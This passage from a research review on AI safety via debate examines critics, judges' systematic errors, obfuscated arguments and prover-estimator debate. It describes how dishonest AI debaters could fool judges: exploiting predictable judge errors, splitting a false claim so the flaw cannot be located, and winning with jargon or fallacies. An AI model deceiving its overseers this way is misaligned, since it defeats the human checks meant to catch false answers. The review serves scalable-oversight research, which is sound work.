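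Adding a prompted critic reduced the hacking. On the programming and Lean problems, the proposer won less often and was right more often. Picking the best of ten critiques barely improved accuracy further on any of the three tasks. A chance to reply helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked less well than debate on the programming problems and the puzzles, but better on the Lean proofs.

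These results can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Only ten of the questions were programming problems, and the more the simulated critic optimises, the more each estimate depends on a handful of critiques. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics helped because they were more likely to find an input that made the program fail. On one problem where even the best critics couldn't find such an input, choosing more persuasive critiques made the proposer less accurate.

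In one case, the program was supposed to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. For a central point with two neighbours, its formula gave 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique put the correct figure at 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct figure is 5: one move to the first neighbour, one back, and an average of three more to reach the second. The strong critique was right that the program was wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge had to answer with a single word and gave no sign of having checked the calculation. An equally confident critique might have persuaded it to reject a correct program.

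Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, a proposer trained against a fixed critic did no better than one trained with no critic, and sometimes did worse.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison, using a game in which an outside checker replaces the judge. A generator writes a program or a short biography, and a critic picks one test it predicts the program will fail or one factual claim it predicts is false. The checker then decides who wins, so the critic gains nothing from a false objection that the checker can detect.

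In Wu and colleagues' programming tasks, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, because the generator learned to avoid what the critic looked for. With a trained critic, the share stayed above 39%. The final scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, were 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems. For biographies, the fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% compared with 81.7%. But the generator achieved this partly by saying less, with about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 with the trained critic. These results are therefore stronger evidence that a fixed critic becomes easier to evade than that training the critic produces a much better generator.

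Several differences between the experiments could explain why Arcadia Alignment found so little benefit from a stronger critic:

- **Learning across questions.** A proposer in training, unlike one using best-of-N, can discover a fixed critic's blind spot on one problem and use it on the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, so this difference could be large.

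- **The number of critiques.** In the best-of-N experiment, even the unoptimised critic's score was an average over many critiques. A follow-up by Arcadia Alignment found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critiques had little effect except on programming problems with replies. A proposer training against one critique at a time has no such average to steady its reward.

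- **The critic's advantage over the judge.** Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably had a clear lead over the open models that judged it. If the fixed critics in the mathematics experiment were no better than the judge at spotting errors, they had little to add.

- **The task.** One failing input is enough to condemn a program, and a prompted critic can often find it. A gap in a mathematical argument doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong, so a critic may need practice to learn which objections this judge will act on. Some of that practice will also teach it to mislead the judge.

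Both findings could be true if a fixed critic is good enough at first but becomes inadequate once the proposer learns to get around it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may start to help only after the proposer has begun to exploit a prompted critic. A direct test would train proposers against fixed and trained critics, with the same judge, problems and number of critiques, until the fixed critic stops catching errors.

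## What happens when judges err in predictable ways?

The honesty guarantees hold only if the judge is right about the smallest claims, or at least makes only random mistakes. Asking the judge again corrects random mistakes, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

Two judges might each get 99% of 1,000 simple claims right but err in different ways. One has a 1% chance of error each time it judges a claim, so asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of a mistake to about 0.03%. The other always gets the same ten claims wrong, so asking again doesn't help. A test on randomly chosen claims would give both about the same score.

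A dishonest debater can exploit predictable errors much more easily than random ones. Suppose Alice defends a false total for a list of about 2,000 numbers, and repeated halving leads to one of about 1,000 pairs, which the judge adds. She can put her whole error into any pair she likes, and Bob has to pursue it to that pair because everything else she says is true. If the judge errs at random on 1% of pairs, she loses 99% of the time. If the judge always adds the same ten pairs wrongly, she can choose one of them, claim the total that matches the judge's mistake, and win every time.

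A dishonest critic can do the same. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob wins if the judge rejects the step he names. If each step has a 1% chance of being a true claim that the judge always rejects, an honest argument of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and Bob only has to find it. The chance is higher for longer arguments.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also consider it crucial to measure how well judges do on the worst claims a debater could steer them to.

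### A protocol that expects some errors

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes the weaker assumption that human judges may be wrong about a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

Alice is trying to establish a statement and Bob is trying to refute it. The post then lets Bob choose a rule that picks out up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the judge's answers to those questions with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this interference.

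Suppose the limit lets Bob overrule ten answers. If Alice's conclusion depends on all 25 steps, he wins by overruling one. If it needs only a majority of 25 independent checks, he can reverse ten and she still has 15. The protocol therefore accepts only conclusions with robust support, much like the robust computations that Chen and colleagues studied, and rejects true statements that rest on a single long chain of reasoning.

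It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters could steer them towards questions that nobody would ordinarily ask. If the debaters chose only questions that people get wrong, the judge would be wrong every time. A reader of the post raised the related objection that the questions that matter to any one dispute are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every one of them.

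Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. The reply suggested comparing people's answers with those of expert teams who have more time. Failing that, a developer could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, though this sets the limit by usefulness rather than safety. Bob's rule also covers too many questions to write down, so the post suggests saving a copy of Bob and asking it, for each question, whether he would overrule the judge. That copy would need to have planned its whole strategy in advance.

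### Judges who have already made up their minds

Judges' prior beliefs can lead them to repeat the same mistakes. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, before and after a debate or a consultancy. In both formats, GPT-4o argued for three rounds and cited sources.

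*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten less familiar scientific and technological topics. It analyses 507 human decisions across five conditions, and each person judged only one session. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

| Topic and judges | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
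|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical judges | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Scientific and technological topics | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges but by only five among sceptics, a difference that was not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, so the gap between them comes from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate. When a consultant arguing for the wrong answer contradicted a judge who had started with the right one, the judge ended up wrong about half the time.

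The judges' confidence seems to have mattered more than their side. Among those who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. This pattern is worrying for the theory because people often feel sure about the mistakes they make every time. However, Rahman and colleagues don't report a test of this decline, and the 2026 study found only a small difference in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

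The 2026 study's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. These judges started below 50%, so replacing all their first answers with coin tosses would have raised their score to about 50%. With a group this small, chance could also explain the difference between 57.6% and 50%, or the nine-point lead over consultancy. The larger COVID-19 study is better evidence that debate helps people with strong opinions, although each of its judges saw several debates and may have improved with practice.

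Other judges saw a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question under debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the debates changed people's wider beliefs, but the score was again not significantly better than guessing.

### Model judges with false beliefs

The same study had several language models judge the debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, most already knew most of the answers:

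| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small open model, did worse with the debate than without it, falling to the level of guessing.

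The researchers then wrote general beliefs into the models' instructions, some true and some false. A judge with a false belief is close to the case that is difficult for the theory, because its mistakes are all biased in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time with a false belief, and debate lowered this to 8%, while consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%. The best result for debate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy rose from about 4% to only 20%.

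These judges may have been role-playing. Their instructions were to respond from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, and a model could reasonably give more weight to either. The result is therefore better evidence of how models follow instructions than of how they would treat a false belief learned in training.

The researchers suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information the judge lacks than when it has to overturn one of the judge's beliefs. That would fit the large gains on QuALITY, where judges started with no opinion.

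### Checking an answer that is probably right

The answer under review can also bias a judge. If a system is usually right, people may look for reasons to agree with it, which is a form of confirmation bias. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers knew that most of the answers were correct. They researched each question online for about 20 minutes, and half of the freelancers also had a list of points to investigate written by GPT-4.

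People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer without doing any research. When the model was wrong, research tended to make them more confident in its answer. Many who found nothing against the answer treated that as support for it. One person who had not understood the legal question sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct".

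The main experiment had no opposing debater, who might have found the contrary evidence for the participants. A preliminary experiment came closer to a debate. Its 192 participants discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and some also read one argument for each possible answer. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Neither experiment included a debate in which the two sides replied to each other.

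Confirmation bias is a particular concern when a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it, because the judge knows from the start which answer the proposer prefers. If the judge trusted the proposer completely, its verdicts would provide no training signal. A persuasive critic can cause the opposite error, making the judge trust the proposer too little, as happened with the judges that Kenton and colleagues used in training.

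### Style that wins debates

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone could change human judges' verdicts. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judge, who had not read the story, had to decide who was guilty. Each debate had six turns, in which the debaters set out the facts, argued their cases and then gave rebuttals.

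The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon or writing more. They applied each technique sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side. They made two versions of each rewrite and kept one unaltered debate per story, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

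The techniques moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% with a technique. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer speeches. None was statistically significant alone, so we can't tell from this study which techniques work.

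Six language models first judged every debate, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it moved at least one of those models towards the side using it and moved none away. They regenerated the rest. Because every rewrite they kept had already swayed a model, the 8.6 points overstate the effect of an arbitrary stylistic change, but this selection is a fair imitation of best-of-N with a model judge.

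A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the rewritten speeches. The researchers changed one side's turns and left the other side's as they were in the original debate, so if the rewritten side used a fallacy, nobody could point it out. The theory relies on an opponent who does that. The experiment therefore shows that judges often don't discount bad rhetoric on their own, but not whether they would after a good reply.

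Some other results suggest that a reply might help. After giving their verdicts, participants tried to identify which side had used a technique. The 30% who identified it correctly had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people may be readier to call a speech manipulative once they have voted against it. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, though nobody has tested whether that would raise accuracy.

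Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this difference may come from the stories rather than from an advantage to speaking first, because the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two. The two figures average to about 52%, so the truth had almost no advantage in these debates.

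### When juries help

Several judges can correct each other if they make different mistakes. If seven people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 71% of the time, and a larger jury does better still. But on a question that misleads 60% of people, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A jury of seven then reaches the right answer only 29% of the time, and a jury of 101 about 2%.

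*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested several kinds of jury. When the researchers combined people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028), but most of the improvement came from the debates themselves, since individual judges in the pooled sessions were right 61.3% of the time afterwards. Majority voting added about one percentage point to that, and weighting by confidence added about four.

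Discussion did not improve accuracy in another condition, where people were right 63.0% of the time after the debate and 62.2% after talking it over for a few minutes.

The researchers tested model juries of three or seven judges in which either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting brought no significant improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. Voudouris and colleagues had predicted this for judges with a shared bias. When the researchers forced panels of three to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion.

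The discussions mostly spread the majority's view. In panels of three copies, a lone judge gave in 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers see this as a possible challenge to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less troubling explanation they offer is that models may hold on to an assigned false belief more firmly than to an assigned true one.

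Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006), and judges who were alone or outnumbered in their answer gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. The judges also had personas of different ages and backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. The researchers never tried simple voting without discussion on a diverse panel, even though the theoretical argument for juries depends on members erring independently, and discussion makes them less independent.

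### Simple claims remain untested

These judges all decided whole cases, whereas the judge in the theorems settles only a small claim at the end of the dispute, such as whether 31 + 9 is 40. The experiments show that judges' errors in free-form debate follow patterns that a debater could exploit. They don't show that people fail at the task the theory gives them, since someone who falls for jargon in a detective story might still add two numbers correctly. However, simple deductions misled Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which suggests that a judge can still err when a problem is broken into small steps.

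Debates about some kinds of work may never reach simple claims. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) concerns AI agents that do research on making AI safe. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that optimisation would skew the agents' mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no agent meant to deceive.

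None of these studies trained debaters against people, so they don't show whether debaters would learn to find a human judge's weaknesses. In the two studies of prior beliefs, debaters facing people didn't know what the judge believed. Liu and colleagues told their models which techniques to use.

A developer could look for this during training by recording the claims that decide debates and paying experts to check a sample of the judge's rulings on them. Suppose the judge's error rate stays at 1% on ordinary claims but rises from 1% to 20% on the claims that decide debates. The debaters would then be steering debates towards claims the judge gets wrong, even if the judge still scored 99% on a standard test.

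## Have the protocols with the strongest guarantees been tested?

Debates between language models rarely narrow to one small claim, because the rules don't ask debaters to break their arguments into smaller ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the instructions call for three rounds of argument under a word limit, recommend "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", and forbid conceding. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a side. Kenton and colleagues trained their models on exchanges of only two or three turns.

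In the theorems, each debate narrows to one small claim that the judge can check, so experiments with free-form debate don't test the theorems directly.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In the most careful attempt to run debates that narrow in this way, people debated physics problems (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020). To get judges who were attentive but not experts, Barnes and Christiano chose people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

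Free-form debate went badly because dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both sides stated their claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. Dishonest debaters then made vague statements early and decided later what those statements had meant. To counter this, the researchers added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

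These rules fixed several problems, but they did not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors.

In a slightly simplified version of their example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. It has exactly one prime factor below its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and makes two claims:

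- There is no factor below X.
- There is no factor between X and the square root.

Bob knows that one of the claims must be false, but to say which one he would have to learn something about the factors, and with enough such answers he could break the code that relies on them. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way, and his chance of still being on the false side after 20 splits is about one in a million. Bob could find the false half of Alice's total for four numbers by redoing the sums, but neither of them can redo the work here.

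Bob can make his own case by presenting the test and a proof that it is reliable. But Alice can reply that his proof has a mistake she can't locate. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's must contain an error. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and almost every step in Alice's is correct too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate, since Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried by the physics problems, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two of them, the researchers had written about 30 claims and were less than halfway through, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

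They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a related statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that F follows from A. The flaw is in A if A is false, and otherwise in the step from A to F. Splitting each part again in the same way gives four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

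The post describes arguments that the researchers constructed, but doesn't report how often obfuscation won. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The debates show that skilled people can construct such arguments, but not how common they would be in debates between trained models.

### What this does to the 2018 guarantee

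The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor RSA-2048, a number that real debaters can't factor. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are, roughly, the problems where one adviser can write out a complete argument that is short enough for the judge to check with the help of random numbers.

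That removes most of the reason for narrowing, because if the complete argument is short enough to write out, the debaters can do so and a checker can go through it. Doubly-efficient debate has this restriction because it requires the full argument in writing.

Random checks can still protect robust arguments, which stay correct unless many steps are wrong. But Barnes and Christiano doubted that enough important decisions could be based on such arguments, because experts are often justified in beliefs that they can't prove step by step to a layperson.

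### Making the liar find the error

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks down the claim. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to say which part is false, only how likely each part is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

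1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule for working out the claim from the subclaims.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A trusted random process draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns them into an answer to the claim. Alice gains if this answer differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
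5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this replaces the random draw.

Alice's payoff in each round is

r^k × a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's earlier probability and v is the answer that comes out, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value of a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The round number k counts down from d to 0. Because r is less than 1, the stakes rise as the debate goes on. Alice also receives r^(d+1) at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

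Take the claim that most of nine published trials support a drug, when in fact six do. Let r be 1/3 and allow only one split, into a subclaim for each trial. Alice truthfully says yes. Bob lies and gives the claim a 10% chance, which Alice calls too low. Bob now has two options:

- **He tells the truth about the trials.** The random draw then shows a majority in favour, and Alice gains 1/3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.3.
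- **He stays consistent with his 10%.** In 90% of draws, at least two of the six good trials must then come out as bad. That is at least 1.8 errors per draw, on average, spread over six trials, so his probability for at least one trial is wrong by 0.3 or more. Alice picks that trial, the judge reads it, and she gains at least 0.3.

Alice expects about 0.31 either way, including her small payoff at the start. If Bob had been honest throughout, she would have received 0.11, so the lie lowers his payoff by 0.2.

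Now suppose that Alice is lying. She supports a false claim with 100 subclaims that must all be true, and nobody, including Alice, can tell which one is false. Bob gives each subclaim a 99% chance and adds that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his correct estimate that the main claim is false. Alice can pick a subclaim and say that 99% is too low, but because she doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't expect to profit. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages to zero.

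### The stability condition

The scheme protects honest arguments only if they don't depend too delicately on their parts. Let z be the list of true answers to the subclaims, and let f be the rule that turns them into an answer to the main claim. Let z′ be any random list in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P[f(z′) ≠ f(z)] ≤ ρε

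If each subclaim has a small probability of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times as large. When six of the nine trials support the drug, ρ is 3. If only five did, one error would reverse the majority and ρ would be 5. For a conclusion that needs all 100 of its subclaims, ρ is 100, because even if each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the errors can fall so that one subclaim is always wrong.

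The 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by changes in each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier ones. Three researchers found the mistake and then joined the paper. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

With r set to 1/ρ, the corrected theorem has two parts:

- **Honest arguments pay.** If Alice can answer every subclaim and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
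- **Lies don't pay on average.** For every strategy of Alice's, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks if Bob uses more computation.

Alice can therefore earn the full payoff only by being right nearly all the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions at an equilibrium where she commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply, known as a Stackelberg equilibrium. (In this result, ε is a chosen error level, not the error in a subclaim.)

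The second part doesn't require stability. If Alice knows the truth but has only an unstable argument for it, she loses, so the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims.

### How demanding the theorem is

Suppose a developer wants Alice to be right more than 95% of the time, with ρ = 4 and five levels of splitting. The theorem as stated requires that Alice can answer the subclaims and that her splits are stable, and each condition may then fail on no more than about one question in 400,000. The reward for honesty is also only 1/4,096, which is hard to detect in training among random rewards.

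Bob's strategy may also require a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on its size that includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For nine trials this factor is about 134 million, and for 99 trials it is a 90-digit number. Strategies that need less computation may exist, but having many independent pieces of evidence, which makes an argument stable, also raises this limit.

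The proof also doesn't give a developer a way to find Bob's strategy. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this procedure "cannot be run". It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him by other means.

### Did it solve the problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and cautioned that they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment but didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break claims down. She also found the paper's title somewhat misleading. The researchers kept the title in 2026, though they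 claim in the abstract only to mitigate the problem.

Barnes objected that the hard part was to accept long, delicate arguments that are true while rejecting obfuscated ones that look the same, rather than to reject every suspicious argument. She didn't think the protocol did this for the examples in her original post. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, replied that the result should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Both have a point, because a developer who fears being deceived gains something from a protocol that doesn't reward obfuscation, but one who wants help with a long mathematical proof, where one wrong step ruins the result, gains much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such proofs to software such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

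Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. In reply to another reader, he added that the result assumes Alice and Bob have similar abilities.

Li and colleagues later designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer to each subclaim, and Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the rule. Suppose Alice claims that six of the nine trials support the drug, when at most four do, which is short of a majority. At least two of her six claims are then false, so if Bob picks one of the six at random, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which ones are false.

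Honesty is then the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, so training would not depend on Bob adapting to Alice. But the chance of catching a lie falls with every level, to 1/ρ^d for d levels. With ρ = 3 and five levels, it is 1 in 243, so the debate would have to run hundreds of times. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Even with an honest Bob helping, the judge's side needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements. This supports Barnes's view, because it means another protocol of the same kind can't make debate work for large, delicate arguments.

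### Training models on the protocol

Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, in what appears to be the only published test of the protocol. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to continue with. At the end, a stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

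Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and then trained separately. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, which follows the theorists' advice to let Bob adapt to each version of Alice. The rewards, however, were not the protocol's:

| | In the protocol | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Loses whatever the prover gains | Minimises the squared gap between its probabilities and the stronger model's true-or-false labels |
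| Prover | Gains by naming the direction of the estimator's errors | Gains by exposing the estimator's errors and by reaching correct final answers |

The estimator improved slightly at first, but then its scores fluctuated without steady progress. Its accuracy on subclaims stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the prover's outputs had moved from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Runs with 3B and 8B models showed the same fluctuations, with prover rewards near zero. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations.

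In a published transcript from the 3B model, the prover's subclaims have little to do with the claim they are supposed to support. The estimator's probabilities are close to 50% at every level, although it could read the story. In some test debates with untrained models, the estimator gave no valid probability.

The measurements suggest that Guan and Hou's 1B prover learned little. Its outputs barely changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit the estimator, and Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration for at most 100 iterations, so it received at most about 20 updates. Their abstract instead describes players that converge to strategies which exploit the estimator or to equilibria that carry no information.

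They diagnose a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, where a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving a model a signal it can learn from. The failures they describe reinforce each other: the checking model struggles to label incoherent subclaims, noisy labels make the estimator worse, and a poor estimator gives the prover little useful feedback. They conclude that the problem is structural and not just one of scale.

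The chain of failures is plausible, but the experiment can't show whether it would persist with better models. Each failure starts with a task the small models did badly, such as writing relevant subclaims or judging them after reading a long story. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and limited computing power among the study's limitations.

The theorem assumes that Alice can split a claim properly and answer its parts, and that Bob replies well to her strategy. These assumptions were not met, so the result doesn't count against the theorem. It is weak evidence against the training method, since it shows that this reward scheme can fail to teach small models anything useful. Mostly, it shows how hard the method is to implement at small scale. Reinforcement learning did change debaters' behaviour in the Google DeepMind experiments, which used a much more capable model and simpler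 rules, so training by reward is not hopeless for debate in general.

The experiment also didn't test obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to address. Guan and Hou didn't build arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any.

They recommend first making the final checks reliable, then collecting coherent subclaims, then training the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and only then letting the players compete. Obfuscated arguments would come last. This order would at least distinguish a failure of the incentives from the players' failure to play the game.

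### Guarantees without experiments

Searches up to early December 2026 turned up no other test of prover-estimator debate with language models. For several other guarantees, there seems to be no direct test at all:

| Guarantee | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 theorem, with repeated splitting | The human physics debates by Barnes and Christiano | Trained debaters and measured success rates |
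| Doubly-efficient debate | Wu and colleagues' critic, which names one failing test or false fact | A full written argument with human judgements as steps |
| Verdicts from a few bits of the transcript | None | Any test with models or people |
| Prover-estimator debate | The training runs by Guan and Hou | The protocol's own payoffs, capable players and hidden flaws |
| The simpler protocol for stable arguments by Li and colleagues | None | Any test with models or people |
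| The protocol that lets Bob overrule some of the judge's answers | None | Any test with models or people |

Larger experiments with free-form debate can't fill these gaps through size alone. Irving thinks that follow-up studies since 2018 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that this has discouraged detailed work on such arguments. Barnes would like experiments to use well-trained human judges and to set a higher standard of success, which is that debate reaches the right answer very reliably. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin usually takes many quick, shallow debates.

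Pfau has proposed a dataset about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that, so the dataset would be a good test of whether stable arguments exist outside tidy examples such as drug trials.

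Factoring would make an easier test to run. A researcher can multiply two primes and keep them secret, then ask one model to defend the claim that the result is prime by splitting up the range of possible factors. The researcher would know where the flaw was and could make it harder to find by choosing larger primes. Running the same questions under the 2018 rules and under prover-estimator debate would show whether an estimator that reports its uncertainty beats a dishonest opponent whose error it can't locate.
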